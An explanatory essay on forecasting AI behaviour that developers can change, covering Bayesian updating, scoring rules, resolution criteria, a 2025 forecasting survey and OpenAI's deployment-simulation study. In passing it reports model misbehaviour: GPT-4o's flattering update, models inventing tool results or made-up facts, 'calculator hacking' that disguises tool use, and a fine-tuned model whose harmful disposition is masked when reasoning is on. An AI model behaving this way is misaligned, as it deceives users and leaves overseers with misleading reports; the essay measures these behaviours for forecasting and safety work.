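# How to update forecasts of AI behaviour that developers' choices affect

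## Fixed properties, developers' choices and the arithmetic of updating

Forecasts of AI behaviour are estimates of what an AI system will do once people use it, such as how often a chatbot will refuse a request, flatter its user or give dangerous advice. As with weather or election forecasts, the forecaster assigns a probability to an outcome and revises it as news comes in. But the system's developer, the company that trained it, can change the system at any time, sometimes without announcing it.

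A forecaster might want to estimate two refusal rates for the same model. The first is the share of a fixed list of 1,000 prompts that a frozen copy of the model refuses, where "frozen" means that nobody will change its weights (the numbers that training produced) again. The second is the share of real conversations that the chatbot product now running on the model will refuse in March 2027. The forecaster could start on either by sending the model some prompts today. Anyone with access to the frozen copy can run the whole list in an afternoon, and the result will still hold next year. But nobody can run the March conversations yet, and by then the developer may have rewritten the model's instructions, swapped in another model or changed the rules about who may ask for what.

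ChatGPT's "adult mode" shows how much a refusal rate can depend on a developer's decision. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced the feature in October 2025. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), OpenAI then delayed it twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date and that the old restrictions still applied to users who asked for erotica. In November 2025, a forecaster estimating how many such requests ChatGPT would refuse the following spring could have sent it ten thousand test prompts and learned almost nothing about whether OpenAI would launch the feature, which was what determined the answer.

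### What a configuration contains

A configuration is everything the developer sets that shapes behaviour. It includes the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's words), filters on inputs and outputs, the tools the model can use, settings such as how long it reasons before answering, and the rules of access. Deployed behaviour is what the system does in real use, with the configuration and users it has at the time.

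Some of these parts change much faster than others, as the timeline in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) shows. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear that the new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI changed the model's instructions within hours, by editing the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the old weights, which took about 24 hours. New weights come more slowly. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly a year, or about one every ten weeks.

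Access rules can be even slower to introduce when they depend on knowing who the user is, and OpenAI had tied adult mode to age checks. Once in place, they split one product into several versions, so two people can send the same message on the same day and fall under different rules. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, describes the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in August 2026 for users it identifies as 13 to 17, which has tighter default limits on self-harm, violence and sexual content.

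A forecaster who watches only the weights will miss a good deal. In spring 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to changes in the product around the model:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
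- On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had sat idle. A bug cleared it again at every turn, and the tool became forgetful. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of replies. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the line went on 20 April.

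InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) pointed out that the weights and the API, the interface other companies' software uses to reach the model, did not change in those weeks. Anyone testing Claude through the API then would have seen nothing wrong.

Researchers nevertheless do most of their testing through APIs. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's website with the API endpoints that OpenAI provides for evaluating the same models, using 56 conversations of 20 turns each in which a second model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website. For GPT-5, the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction. When the team tested one API endpoint again two months later, its behaviour had reversed. The sample is small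 and the human graders agreed only moderately, so the exact sizes of the gaps are not very reliable. But because the gap changes direction from one model to the next, forecasters cannot correct for it with a standard adjustment.

### How fixed is fixed?

A fixed property is a quantity that no later decision can change. A frozen model's score on a fixed test comes closest, but only if the test conditions are fixed too, because the score depends on the model's settings as well as its weights. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then questioned it about other matters. With reasoning switched on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched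 off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew.

Measurements vary even under identical conditions because a model's answers are partly random. Kaplan cites earlier work in which the same version of a GPT model, asked the same thing again, gave a different answer 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. This is ordinary measurement noise, which averages out over repeated trials.

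One company's change of mind matters less to a forecast of the best score that any model will reach on some benchmark by the end of 2027, because several developers are chasing the record and nobody can take it back once a model has set it. But the record still depends on how much effort developers make. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, largely assume that present trends in investment and scaling will persist, and they name what could disrupt them: a technical plateau, shortages of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash or regulation. They also distinguish the date when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from the date when people can widely use it. Legal, regulatory or strategic constraints can delay wide use, so a forecaster who correctly predicts when a capability will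 exist may still be wrong about when a product will offer it.

Deployed behaviour is at the opposite end of the range from fixed properties. It is a choice-dependent quantity, meaning that its value depends on decisions the developer has yet to make or can reverse. Refusal is an example. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a comparison of eight model releases, found that the newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often by default than their predecessors, while one newer Qwen model refused slightly more often.

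Over a few weeks, "the same as now" is still usually a decent forecast of deployed behaviour, and the large misses come when somebody changes something. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to several chatbots repeatedly over 25 days. For Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus, scores on presidential actions drifted by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average, less than the 0.67 to 0.88 that separated them from other companies' models on a single day. Some of that drift probably came from shuffling the order of the questions. Mistral's chatbot drifted by as much as 1.0 because of a change of system.

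### Updating by odds

The standard method for revising a probability is Bayes' rule, and its easiest form uses odds. Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so 50% is 1 to 1 and 80% is 4 to 1. The forecaster starts with prior odds, from before the new evidence, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The product is the posterior odds, or, as *Bayes' rule* writes it:

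posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster puts even odds on the claim that an update has made a chatbot more flattering. A quick test then gives a high reading, which would happen 60% of the time if the claim were true and 15% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4, so odds of 1 to 1 become 4 to 1. The forecaster converts these odds to a probability by dividing the first term by the sum of both, a step that *Introduction to Bayes' rule* calls normalizing: 4/(4 + 1) = 80%. The same result would move someone who started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, to only 4 to 9, or about 31%.

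The usual mistake is to treat the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, as the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* has an example in which 57% of the people who died in a given year were senior citizens. That figure is the probability that someone who died was a senior, which is much larger than the probability that a senior died. Similarly, if a test reads high in 60% of the cases where a chatbot has become more flattering, a high reading does not make it 60% probable that the chatbot has become more flattering.

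The likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. A second, unrelated test with a ratio of 4 would raise the odds from 4:1 to 16:1, or a probability of 94%. If the second test merely rewords the first, most of that increase is unjustified. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of most questions and, for this reason, treated each question, rather than each paraphrase, as the independent unit in the statistics.

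### Today's forecast and tomorrow's

From the same arithmetic follows a rule about the forecaster's own future opinions: today's probability must equal the expected value of tomorrow's. Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* derives it in a few lines. For a claim H and possible evidence E,

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

Before running the flattery test, the forecaster at 50% should give a high reading a probability of 37.5%, the average of 60% and 15%. A high reading would raise the forecast to 80%, and an ordinary one would lower it to 32%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two forecasts average to exactly 50%, as the rule requires. A forecaster who would raise the estimate after a high reading but leave it unchanged after an ordinary one is breaking the rule.

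A forecast can be more likely to fall than to rise, as long as its expected change is zero. If a developer has a 20% chance of releasing some feature before a deadline, including a 4% chance of releasing it this week, then a week without a release should lower the forecast to about 17%. The forecast will fall in most weeks, and these small falls balance the small chance of a release that would send it to 100%, so a long run of small moves in one direction can be rational.

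Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show how much total movement to expect from a rational forecaster on a yes-or-no question. They define uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the current probability, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Their example is a bet that two coin tosses will both land heads. The probability starts at 1/4, so uncertainty starts at 3/16 and ends at 0 when the result is known. If the first toss is heads, p rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 5/16. If the first toss is tails, p drops to 0, for a movement of 1/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected movement is 3/16. A forecaster who keeps making large changes over many questions without becoming more certain is probably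 reacting to noise.

### Scoring the result

Once the outcome is in, a score measures how good the probability was. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tackled the problem for weather forecasts, and the Brier score bears his name. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A forecast of 80% costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not; a forecast of 50% costs 0.25 either way. Lower is better. (Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every figure.)

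The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 80% scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it does not. The logarithmic and Brier scores diverge at the extremes. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong scores 0.98 under Brier's rule, close to its maximum of 1, and 4.61 under the logarithmic rule, which has no maximum. Giving a developer's change of policy a probability of nearly zero therefore risks a very large penalty under the logarithmic rule.

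Both scores reward honest forecasts, but not every plausible rule does. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) also lists the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely expects a penalty of 0.32 for saying 80% and 0.20 for saying 100%. Under the Brier score, the expected penalties are 0.16 and 0.20, so the honest forecast is better.

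### When a decision overrides the evidence

Evidence about a fixed property accumulates, and a developer's later announcements don't make the estimate less precise. If the frozen model refuses 300 of the 1,000 prompts, an estimate from a random 100 of them has a standard error, or typical miss, of a little over four percentage points. After 400 prompts the standard error is under two points, and after all 1,000 the only remaining uncertainty comes from randomness in the model's answers.

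Suppose the product refuses 6% of real conversations today, and the forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that the developer will relax its policy before March and lower the rate to about 2%. Another thousand conversations, or a deployment simulation that replays past ones with the next model, would improve the estimates of 6% and 2%, but not the 25%, which has to come from evidence about the company. The forecast has to weigh each of the company's options by its probability. If the policy changes, the 6% estimate will no longer describe the product, though it may become useful again if the developer reverses the change. When OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in April 2025, measurements from before the update again described what users were getting.

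The expected-value rule also holds for forecasts that depend on developers' choices, but a single update can be large. A forecaster who was 97% sure in September 2025 that ChatGPT would still refuse erotica the next spring might reasonably have dropped to 50% after Altman's announcement. By Augenblick and Rabin's measure, uncertainty would have risen from 0.03 to 0.25 in a day, even though the model had not changed.

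Developers' decisions are also evidence, because developers see things that outsiders do not. When OpenAI launched the flattering update, its offline tests and user trials looked good, though some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. An outsider who took the launch as a sign of good internal results would have been right, but the results themselves were misleading about the model. The rollback was better evidence, because OpenAI was far more likely to withdraw the update if the flattery was serious than if it was not. It also showed roughly how much trouble OpenAI would tolerate before acting. By the expected-value rule, anyone who would have treated a rollback as evidence of serious flattery should have been slightly reassured by each day that passed without one.

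## Stating the question and finding out who can change the answer

A forecast needs a question with one answer that somebody can later look up. "Will ChatGPT become more permissive next year?" has no such answer, because two people could watch the product all year and disagree about what happened. The forecaster therefore names the behaviour, the configuration, the period and whoever will measure the result, then lists every decision that could change the answer, the measurement or the meaning of the terms. If one decision creates more uncertainty than everything else, the forecaster splits the question by the possible outcomes of that decision.

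### Four things to name

Suppose the question is how often ChatGPT will refuse requests for erotica in March 2027. The question needs a definition of refusal that covers awkward cases, such as a reply that tones the scene down without declining to write it. It helps to attach a few sample replies, each marked as a refusal or not.

The forecaster should specify whether the question is about today's weights and system prompt or whatever ChatGPT is running in March, since OpenAI's later decisions affect only the second. The forecaster should also specify the type of user and whether they use the website or the API, because both can change the result.

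The measurement period matters because some changes are brief. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, so a single measurement could have caught or missed it, while a monthly average would have understated the change.

Outsiders can measure refusals by sending test prompts, but only OpenAI can count refusals across real conversations. If a question relies on OpenAI's count, its answer also depends on whether OpenAI publishes it.

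### Who can change the answer

For the erotica question, a first list of decisions might look like this:

| Decision | Who can make it | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Launch adult mode | OpenAI | The refusal rate |
| Replace the model or edit the system prompt | OpenAI | The refusal rate |
| Require age checks by law | A legislature | Who may ask, and so the refusal rate |
| Block accounts that send automated test prompts | OpenAI | The measurement |
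| Switch to new test prompts or a new grader | The testers | The measurement |
| Redraw the line between romance and erotica in the usage rules | OpenAI | The definition |

The developer makes most of these decisions, but governments can also restrict a release outright. The LEAP panel of AI forecasters has been asked about this possibility. The forecaster should write next to each decision a rough probability that it happens in the period and a guess at how much it would change the answer.

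Those two numbers show whether to split. Take the earlier example of a 6% refusal rate and a 25% chance of a policy change that would lower it to 2%. A yes-or-no decision with probability p adds a standard deviation of

gap between the two answers × √(p(1 − p))

which here is 4 × √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 1.7 percentage points. A sample of 1,000 conversations measures the 6% with a standard error of about 0.75 points. The decision is the larger source of uncertainty by a factor of more than two, so the forecaster should split the question:

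1. Write the decision as its own yes-or-no question, with a deadline: "Will OpenAI let verified adults in the United States generate erotica in ChatGPT by 28 February 2027?"
2. Write a question about the behaviour for each possible decision. The answers are conditional forecasts, meaning forecasts of an outcome given that a stated condition holds.
3. Check that the branches cover every case and do not overlap. A launch for paying users only has to fall clearly into one of them.
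4. Multiply each conditional forecast by the probability of its branch and add the results: 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 6% = 5%.

The forecaster should keep all the numbers, because the combined 5% matches neither of the two outcomes that could happen. Only one branch will come true, which makes the forecast harder to score. Splitting on every decision also quickly produces too many branches, since five yes-or-no decisions make 32. One or two splits are usually enough, and the forecaster can account for the remaining decisions by widening the forecast's range. The resolution criteria, the written rules for settling the question, should cover unlikely events that would make the question meaningless, such as OpenAI closing ChatGPT.

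### Five benchmark forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers about AI, ran a survey with questions of both kinds. Some asked for the best score any AI system would reach on a public test by the end of 2025, and others asked how OpenAI would classify the risks of its own models. The survey had 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, according to the final write-up by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

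The median forecasts for the five benchmarks came out as follows. On RE-Bench, 1 is the score of an expert's reference solution.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey ran | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
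| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

This is a good record for a year of fast change. Some respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of those ranges contained it.

The FrontierMath median makes the forecasting look more accurate than it was, though. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the reported score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to about 24%, already higher than the median that earlier respondents had given for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the median was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 people on the survey's leaderboard forecast before o3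 and 275 after. The near-perfect 40% came from pooling these two groups, and a different mix would have given a different median. Because the comparison is between groups, it does not show how much the news would have changed any one person's forecast.

The later group may have overshot partly because a different organisation did the measuring. The 24% was OpenAI's own result, but the question resolved on Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 scored at most 18.7%.

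Cybench was the clearest miss. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents had left and found that many expected AI companies to hold back high scores. They reasoned that a strong result on a hacking test would suggest that a model could help attackers, and would bring scrutiny. These respondents were right that a published score depends on a decision to publish, but they overestimated the companies' reluctance. They may also have overestimated how much that reluctance mattered, since outsiders can run Cybench too. The US AI Safety Institute had already tested OpenAI's o1 and got 45%, but the survey's organisers did not know this and told respondents that the record was 35%. For someone who expected a gain of 27 points, starting from the true record would have raised the forecast from 62% to 72% and halved the error.

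Other people's decisions also affected the remaining benchmarks. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after are hard to compare. The RE-Bench question specified seven tasks, but the result that settled it covered five. For SWE-bench Verified, Binksmith and colleagues refused to count o3's 71.7% because they understood it to be the best of five attempts, yet Epoch AI's table uses it as a starting point. The Cybench question specified 40 tasks. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who finished third in the survey, noted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic had run only 39, of which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32. The missing task hardly matters, because the score with it included would have been between 80% and 82.5%.

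Developers' effort affected the scores too. Anthropic often puts its SWE-bench Verified score first when it announces a model, and some people's job is to raise that score. Several respondents cited this as a reason to expect fast progress, and the median forecast was seven points too high.

### Four questions that OpenAI would answer about itself

The survey's risk questions depended much more on one company's decisions. They were about the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's procedure for judging whether its models could contribute to severe harm. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories, including CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats). The questions covered "pre-mitigation" scores, which OpenAI gave to research versions of a model without the released version's safety training.

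| Category | Rise in question | Median probability | Epoch AI's resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| CBRN | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

Test results informed these ratings, but an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decided them. Anyone forecasting a rating therefore had to predict what the committee would conclude about models that did not exist yet, under rules that OpenAI could rewrite.

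OpenAI did rewrite them in April 2025, shortly after two of the survey's questions had been answered. On 31 January, eleven days after the survey closed, OpenAI (2025) rated o3-mini medium for model autonomy, the first model to reach that level. On 25 February, OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) gave the first medium rating for cybersecurity. Seven weeks later, version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) abolished the low and medium levels, on the grounds that they had played no practical part in the work. If the company had released deep research in May, the cybersecurity question might have had no answer either.

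The new framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and OpenAI decided that persuasion did not qualify. It moved the subject to its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). As a result, nobody will ever score the survey's 40% forecast. The decision that mattered was whether OpenAI would drop a category, and the survey had not asked how likely that was.

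### Two write-ups, two answers

All four questions took OpenAI's o1-preview model as the baseline, but the mid-year and final write-ups give different starting levels for it. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues wrote that it had scored low on CBRN and medium on cybersecurity, while Epoch AI's final table lists medium for CBRN and low for cybersecurity. Epoch AI's table is correct. OpenAI (2024) rated the model medium for CBRN and persuasion and low for cybersecurity and model autonomy in its system card, the safety report that accompanied the model. Anyone who relied on the May version would have thought that CBRN had to rise two levels and that the cybersecurity question had been true before the survey opened.

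The write-ups also differ on the result of the CBRN question, and in this case the system cards do not show which result is right. In May the organisers expected to call it ambiguous, because the new framework tracked CBRN differently. Epoch AI later resolved it as Yes and named GPT-5.2 as a model that seemed to have met the threshold.

The survey had asked whether OpenAI would report a system with "a pre-mitigation score of High or higher on CBRN". What OpenAI did differed from that in several ways:

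- **The category changed.** The new framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities. Nuclear and radiological ones moved to a list of subjects for further research.
- **The threshold changed.** Under the old rules, a model could reach High by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by helping someone with basic training create a CBRN threat. The new rules move help with new threats up to Critical. High now requires meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.
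- **The company took a precaution.** In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published in July, it "decided to treat" the product as High while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI used almost the same words about GPT-5's reasoning model.

It is sensible to resolve the question as Yes, because OpenAI applied the High level and its safeguards. But a strict reader could resolve it as No, because OpenAI had not found that these models met the threshold, and another reader could void it along with the persuasion question. Epoch AI took the result as a sign that forecasters had underestimated how much models can help novices. OpenAI's statements about ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 support the weaker conclusion that the company thought such help was likely enough to prepare for.

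How well the forecasters score depends on how CBRN is resolved. If it counts as Yes, the three median probabilities have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. If it counts as No, the average is 0.12, which is good.

Loose wording also makes it hard to tell what a forecast means. The same one-sentence question drew nine early forecasters on the forecasting platform Metaculus, where it was titled *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024). The community forecast was 40%, and Metaculus later showed 10%. People may have become less worried about the models or more doubtful that a new framework could produce a "CBRN score", and we can't tell which from the number alone.

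### What nine questions can prove

Nine questions are far too few to show that people forecast benchmarks well and companies' decisions badly. The benchmark questions asked for a number and the others for a probability, so their errors can't be compared on a common scale. If the forecasts of 60%, 30% and 65% were perfectly calibrated and the questions were independent, all three would still resolve Yes about 12% of the time. The questions were not independent, since one year of rapid progress could raise every benchmark score and every risk rating together.

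The survey's revenue question is another exception to the pattern. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the outcome was $30.4 billion. No single decision explains that gap, although an outdated starting figure probably accounts for some of it.

An older tournament shows that people can also do badly on benchmarks. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusual accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they had given to what later happened:

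| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the superforecasters had given these outcomes a probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. No single company's policy decided any of the outcomes, yet the forecasts were still far too low. The two results show that a well-defined question can still be very hard to forecast. They don't show that people have since become better at forecasting, because these forecasters were looking further ahead than AI Digest's respondents and were a different kind of group.

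### Rules for resolution criteria

Most of the trouble with the survey's questions was avoidable, and a few rules would have prevented it:

- Attach a dated copy of every definition that somebody else controls, and say what will count as a successor if they replace it.
- Decide in advance what happens if the category, test or product disappears. The question can become void or resolve as No, but forecasters need to know which.
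- Specify the test conditions, including the version of the test, the number of attempts and whose measurement counts. Name a second source in case the first stops publishing.
- Give the starting value with its date and source, and check it against the original document.
- Say whether a provisional or precautionary announcement is enough.
- Name the person who will settle the question, preferably someone with no forecast at stake. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who was in charge of the survey's resolutions, also took part, and kept his name off the leaderboard for that reason.

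Applied to the CBRN question, using only what the organisers could have known in December 2024, the rules might give this:

1. **Main question.** Between 1 January and 31 December 2025 (UTC), will OpenAI publish a system card that rates any of its models High or above for CBRN risk before mitigations, or announces that OpenAI is treating a model as if it had that rating?
2. **Definition.** "High" has the meaning given in the attached 2023 framework. If OpenAI replaces the framework, a new category counts as long as it covers biological weapons and its threshold includes meaningful help to novices in making a known threat.
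3. **Question about the evidence.** Will OpenAI state in such a card that its evidence shows the model meets the threshold?
4. **Question about the category.** Will OpenAI still have a qualifying category on 31 December 2025? If it drops the category before any model qualifies, this question resolves as No and the first and third become void.
5. **Settlement.** Two named people who have not forecast will read the system cards, and a third will decide if they disagree.

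The main question would have resolved as Yes on 17 July 2025, when OpenAI published the card for ChatGPT agent. Neither that card nor the one for GPT-5 would have been enough for a Yes on the evidence question. A forecaster who expected OpenAI to act before it had proof could have given the main question 60% and the evidence question 15%, but the survey allowed only one number.

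## Estimating behaviour under a given configuration

After forecasting the developer's decisions separately, a forecaster still has to estimate the misbehaviour rate under each possible decision, assuming the developer changes nothing more. This rate is the share of ordinary replies or conversations in which a defined unwanted behaviour occurs. For a product already in use, the developer can draw a random sample of recent conversations, count the bad replies and expect next month's rate to be similar. A model that nobody has used yet has no conversations to sample, so developers have mostly tested new models on prompts chosen for their difficulty. Such tests are a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use.

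From one model to the next, the rate of unsafe replies can fall much more on hard test prompts than in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff, reports that GPT-5.1 gave unsafe replies to 15.9% of OpenAI's hard prompts about hate and its successor, GPT-5.2, to 2.1%, a roughly sevenfold drop. In real ChatGPT conversations, the rate of hateful replies only halved, from 38 to 18 per 100,000.

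### Replaying real conversations

The team tested a more direct method, deployment simulation, which replays real past conversations with the unreleased model:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
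4. Freeze the instructions for the graders (language models that label each reply) and count the bad replies. Their share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Freezing the graders keeps the comparison fair, since a stricter grader would make the released model look worse than the forecast. The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it misses changes in what users write once they get used to the new model. The team tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement.

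Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, held from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. Their graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence, and most of the others concern deception, such as inventing the results of a web search. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI learn from their data. The team left out business accounts, the API and any conversation with an attached file, where rates of misbehaviour could be quite different. OpenAI said in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) that it had started using the method before releases.

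### How good the forecasts were

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Among harmful-content categories, there were 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses were about extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so they predicted no direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7, which narrows the simulation's lead from five cases to two. Across all 20 categories, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of changes of that size.

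The forecasts also had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 category-model pairs. A log scale suits rates that range from about 1 to more than 300 per 100,000, because a miss by a factor of two counts the same whether the rate is low or high. But much of this correlation arises because some behaviours are always more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's real rates.

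Reusing the old rate turned out to be hard to beat on accuracy too. These are six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
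| Presenting facts it knows to be made up | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the tripling in false reports about tools, which a forecast based on GPT-5.2's rate would have missed, but its estimates for made-up facts and calculator hacking were badly wrong. It was more accurate than GPT-5.2's rate in 11 of the 20 categories, though its average logarithmic score was no better. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less.

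That split is of limited use in forecasting, because nobody knows in advance which rates will change. A forecaster needs to know how far to trust the simulation when it predicts a large change. In eight cases, the simulated forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them, and the forecast scored better than the old rate in four. On this evidence, a simulated change is a reason to move the forecast part of the way from the old rate to the simulated one.

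Some of the error is a constant bias, which a forecaster can try to remove. For GPT-5.2, the simulated harassment rate was 37.6 and the real rate was 56.0. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 36.5, almost no change from the simulated rate for GPT-5.2. Reducing the real 56.0 in the same proportion gives 54, which is much closer than 36.5 to the eventual 63.4. Of the nine harmful-content categories with enough published figures, this correction would have clearly helped in four and clearly hurt in two.

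The team registered its first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The table shows the 20 April forecasts. After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, and both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison.

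The original March forecasts did slightly worse on average than the old rates. They did better than the hard prompts, but by a margin that luck alone would produce about 13% of the time. For the April forecasts that figure was 0.6%, and after the corrections it was 4.7%. The team disclosed all of this and doesn't call the final result confirmatory. The team ran the forecasts for the earlier models after those models had been released, so the method has been tested before a release only once, and it did not clearly beat the alternatives.

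### The calculator error

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted that it would nearly disappear in GPT-5.4, but its rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

To find the cause, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any gap between that result and the real rate must come from the simulated environment. To isolate the effect of different conversations, the team compared GPT-5.4's replies to its own users with its replies to GPT-5.2's users. The simulated environment accounted for most of the largest errors. If it had matched the real one perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that its software for generating replies differed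 from the software behind ChatGPT, and says it has fixed this.

Tools pose a harder problem, because their results depend on things outside the conversation, such as the files in a repository or the state of a website. An untested model could cause damage if it acted on live systems, so Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools. They gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model that saw a real and a simulated session side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, where 50% would be chance. However, the team had tuned the simulator against this kind of judge, so a different judge might be better at telling the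 sessions apart.

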